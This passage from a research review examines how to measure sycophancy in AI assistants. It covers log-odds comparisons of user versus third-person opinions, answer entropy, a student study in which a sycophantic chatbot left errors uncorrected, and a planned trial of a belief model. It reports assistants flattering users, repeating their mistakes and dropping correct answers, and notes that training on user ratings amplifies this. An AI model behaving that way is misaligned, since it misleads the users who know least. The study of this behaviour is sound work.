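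The rise is no more reassuring than the fall, because both mean that the model's answer depended on what the student had said, so the students who know least would get the worst help. But Arvin's models are old, and they had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out their reasoning first. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts corrected mistakes as well as abandoned right answers, and finds that the balance between them depends on how much a model may write before it answers. A test should therefore allow replies as long as the ones users normally get.

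Testing with correct users also shows whether a method for reducing sycophancy has made a model reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test with 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. A simulated user then suggested the right answer but added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections.

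Other methods seem to avoid this problem. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This cut sycophancy to nearly zero in the six models tested, and they still responded to real evidence. Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked less well and sometimes backfired.

### The user's opinion and someone else's

Some questions, such as whether it was fair to shout at a doctor, have no answer key. A model that changes its answer to such a question after hearing an opinion may be treating the opinion as evidence, which can be reasonable. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from sycophancy by changing who holds the opinion.

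They asked models for probabilities in three kinds of task: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a given culture. In one version of each question, nobody gave an opinion. In another, a named third person believed in a particular answer, and in another the user believed in it. Atwell and colleagues count the shift from the third-person version to the user version as sycophancy. They measure it in log-odds:

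log[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log[p(third person) / (1 − p(third person))],

where p is the probability that the model gives in each version.

A third person's opinion shifted GPT-4o mini's log-odds by 0.32 on average, and presenting the opinion as the user's added another 0.08. An estimate of 50% would have risen to 58% with the third person's opinion and to 60% with the user's. Without the third-person comparison, a tester would have attributed the whole ten-point rise to sycophancy, though only about two points depended on who held the opinion.

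A small Llama model with 3 billion parameters did the opposite. The third person's opinion lowered its estimate slightly and the user's raised it a lot, equivalent to going from 50% to 48% and then to 63%. Atwell and colleagues found a statistically significant extra shift towards the user in all six untrained models they compared this way, but the shift was as small in Claude Haiku 4.5 as in GPT-4o mini.

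The third person is an imperfect control. Users often know more about their own situation than a stranger does, so an assistant may have good reason to give their opinion more weight. Mentioning only one person's opinion may also hint that the user shares it, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge.

They also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not happen. Bayes' theorem uses these numbers to give the probability the model should reach after seeing the evidence. The user's opinion increased the error when the model had already moved too far towards the outcome, and usually reduced it when the model hadn't moved far enough. A smaller error can come from two mistakes that cancel out, so developers shouldn't take it as proof of better reasoning.

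### Sycophancy or uncertainty?

A model may also give way because it doesn't know the answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured each model's uncertainty before applying any pressure. They put every question to the model 50 or 100 times and calculated the entropy of its answers,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of runs that gave each answer. H is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time, and 1 if it divides its answers evenly between two options. In a separate conversation, the researchers let the model choose one of four options, then suggested a fifth, wrong option and recorded whether the model switched to it.

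| Model and subject | Switched when H was 0 | Switched when H was above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models, economics | 10% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 7% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4, business | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4, medical diagnosis | 17% | 18% |

Most models gave in to the user more often when they were uncertain, though the size of the effect varied widely. An assistant that gives in because it is unsure might do better if it looked up the answer, while one that drops an answer it otherwise always gives probably needs a different policy.

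Guo and colleagues call switching at H = 0 "pure sycophancy". That may be too strong, because a model that gives the same answer 100 times may be consistently wrong. Shapira and colleagues found that models follow users about as often when only a grader will see the reply, which also suggests that some of this switching has little to do with pleasing anyone.

### A test on people

Scripted conversations keep the user's words fixed, but real users adapt to the assistant they are talking to. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that this can make a benchmark and a live test rank the same two models differently. Measuring the outcome therefore requires tests with real people.

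*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, with 10 to 15 minutes and a different chatbot for each. A separate language model that could see the solutions gave both chatbots a list of the student's apparent misconceptions. Only one chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic. The chatbots therefore had the same kind of estimate of the student's beliefs and differed only in the decision about how to respond.

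Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, the latter indistinguishable from no improvement. Their questions to the two chatbots contained misconceptions at similar rates, so the difference came mainly from the replies.

The students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using a chatbot, on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot moved their mistaken beliefs towards the truth, while the sycophantic one had no significant effect on them. Neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already right. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the main benefit was a change in how strongly students held each belief.

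Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy. Some blamed themselves for the poor results. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had been less useful because they had asked it uninformed questions.

The sample is small, and real assistants aren't instructed to validate mistakes, so the 44-point gap is weak evidence about ordinary products. But the experiment shows that an assistant can have a good record of someone's misconceptions and still leave them uncorrected. It can't show whether the record helped, because both chatbots had one. Bo and colleagues report that the record made GPT-4.1, the model behind the chatbots, more likely to correct mistakes even without an instruction to do so. That is encouraging for belief models, though the software that wrote the record had the correct answers, which a general assistant often lacks.

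Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested an assistant without that advantage. They asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then with GPT-4o. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, and the more of a person's mistakes GPT-4o repeated, the worse their final ranking tended to be. Some participants then learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and ask for criticism. Afterwards, GPT-4o was less likely to copy their wrong items in the same positions, but it repeated as many of the wrong items as before. The assistant therefore still needs to be tested, even if its users are trained.

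### A trial of the belief model

To find out what a belief model adds, researchers could give half the participants an assistant that keeps a record of their beliefs and the other half the same assistant without one. Both versions would have the same instruction to correct false beliefs that affect the reply. The version without the record would get unrelated text of the same length. The trial would have five steps:

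1. Participants mark 40 statements about health, science and money as true or false. The assistant never sees their answers.
2. For each person, the researchers choose four statements that the person got wrong and four that they got right.
3. A computer randomly assigns each person to one version of the assistant.
4. In two sessions on different days, participants work through everyday problems that involve the eight beliefs, such as advising a friend with a cold. Each belief matters in both sessions, so the assistant can use what it recorded the first time.
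5. A week later, participants answer new questions about the same eight beliefs without the assistant. One might ask what to do with leftover antibiotics when a child has flu.

Each participant would be tested on both their false beliefs and their true ones. The main result would be the share of false beliefs they gave up, and the safety check would be the share of true beliefs they kept. Some false answers will disappear without any help because people guessed on the first questionnaire, but random assignment makes this about equally common in both groups.

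The same trial would test the other layers. The researchers could compare the assistant's record with the first questionnaire to check its estimate of people's beliefs, and read the conversations to see whether it corrected the errors it had recorded. If it recorded and corrected most errors, but people still gave the old answers a week later, the researchers would need to improve the explanations rather than the belief model.

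*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring. Its tutors never saw the final test, and the assistant in this trial shouldn't either. The tutors did see each student's mistakes on the first test, but the assistant should not, because finding those mistakes is part of its task. A third group without an assistant would also be worth adding, because in the Turkish trial only the comparison with the group without AI showed that GPT Tutor had not improved exam scores.

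### How many people the trial needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. An effect size of 0.2 is a reasonable target, since tutoring software rarely achieves more than that on standardised tests. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the power. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. With d = 0.2, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392.

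| Effect size | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,568 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.5 | 63 |

Suppose the share of false beliefs that people give up has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would then be 5 points, such as a rise from 40% to 45%. If each person started with four false beliefs, that would be one extra correction for every five people.

If 15% of participants don't return for the final test, the researchers need to recruit about 460 people per group. Adjusting for a score from the first questionnaire could reduce this. If that score had a correlation of 0.5 with the final result, the number needed per group, before allowing for dropout, would fall by a quarter, from 392 to 294.

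A trial of this size would be large for the field but not unprecedented. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists samples of 95, 187, 275 and 759 people, among others. Bo and colleagues needed only 24 students because each one used both chatbots and the researchers were looking for an effect of 0.6. Having everyone use both versions would reduce the number of participants needed here too, but someone corrected by one version might become more careful with the other.

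Even a gain of 0.2 may be optimistic, since human tutors who explained students' algebra errors did no better than tutors who retaught the method. If the trial found no difference at all, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.14, which would rule out a gain of 0.2 but not one of 0.1.

The safety check needs a stricter rule than "no significant difference", because a trial can miss real harm. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss of true beliefs they would accept, and require the confidence interval to exclude anything worse. Suppose they accept a loss of up to 3 percentage points, and the standard deviation for this measure is 15 points. If both groups kept 90% of their true beliefs, the interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 2 points, and the belief model would pass. If people with the belief model kept only 88%, the interval would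 extend to about −4, and the model would fail.

### Why user satisfaction cannot be the outcome

Students in Bo and colleagues' experiment gave both chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, although they achieved almost nothing with one of them. A trial based on users' ratings would have been much easier to run, but it would have found no important difference between the chatbots.

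Users can also give an assistant a low rating for being right. One student told the less sycophantic chatbot that a model couldn't be overfitting (learning its training examples too closely) because it used only six features. The chatbot correctly disagreed, but the student ignored its advice and later rated it low for reliability because of that advice. The chatbot's estimate and decision were both right, but the outcome was bad and the student blamed the chatbot for the wrong reason.

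Satisfaction becomes an even worse measure when developers train a model to increase it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy often grows during training on people's preferences between replies. It proves that this happens when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. Bo and colleagues describe a case from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI attributed the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

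Researchers should still record ratings and how often people return, because an assistant can't correct people who stop using it. Specific questions may also reveal more than general ones. The students in Bo and colleagues' study rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, even though most could not say how the two chatbots differed.
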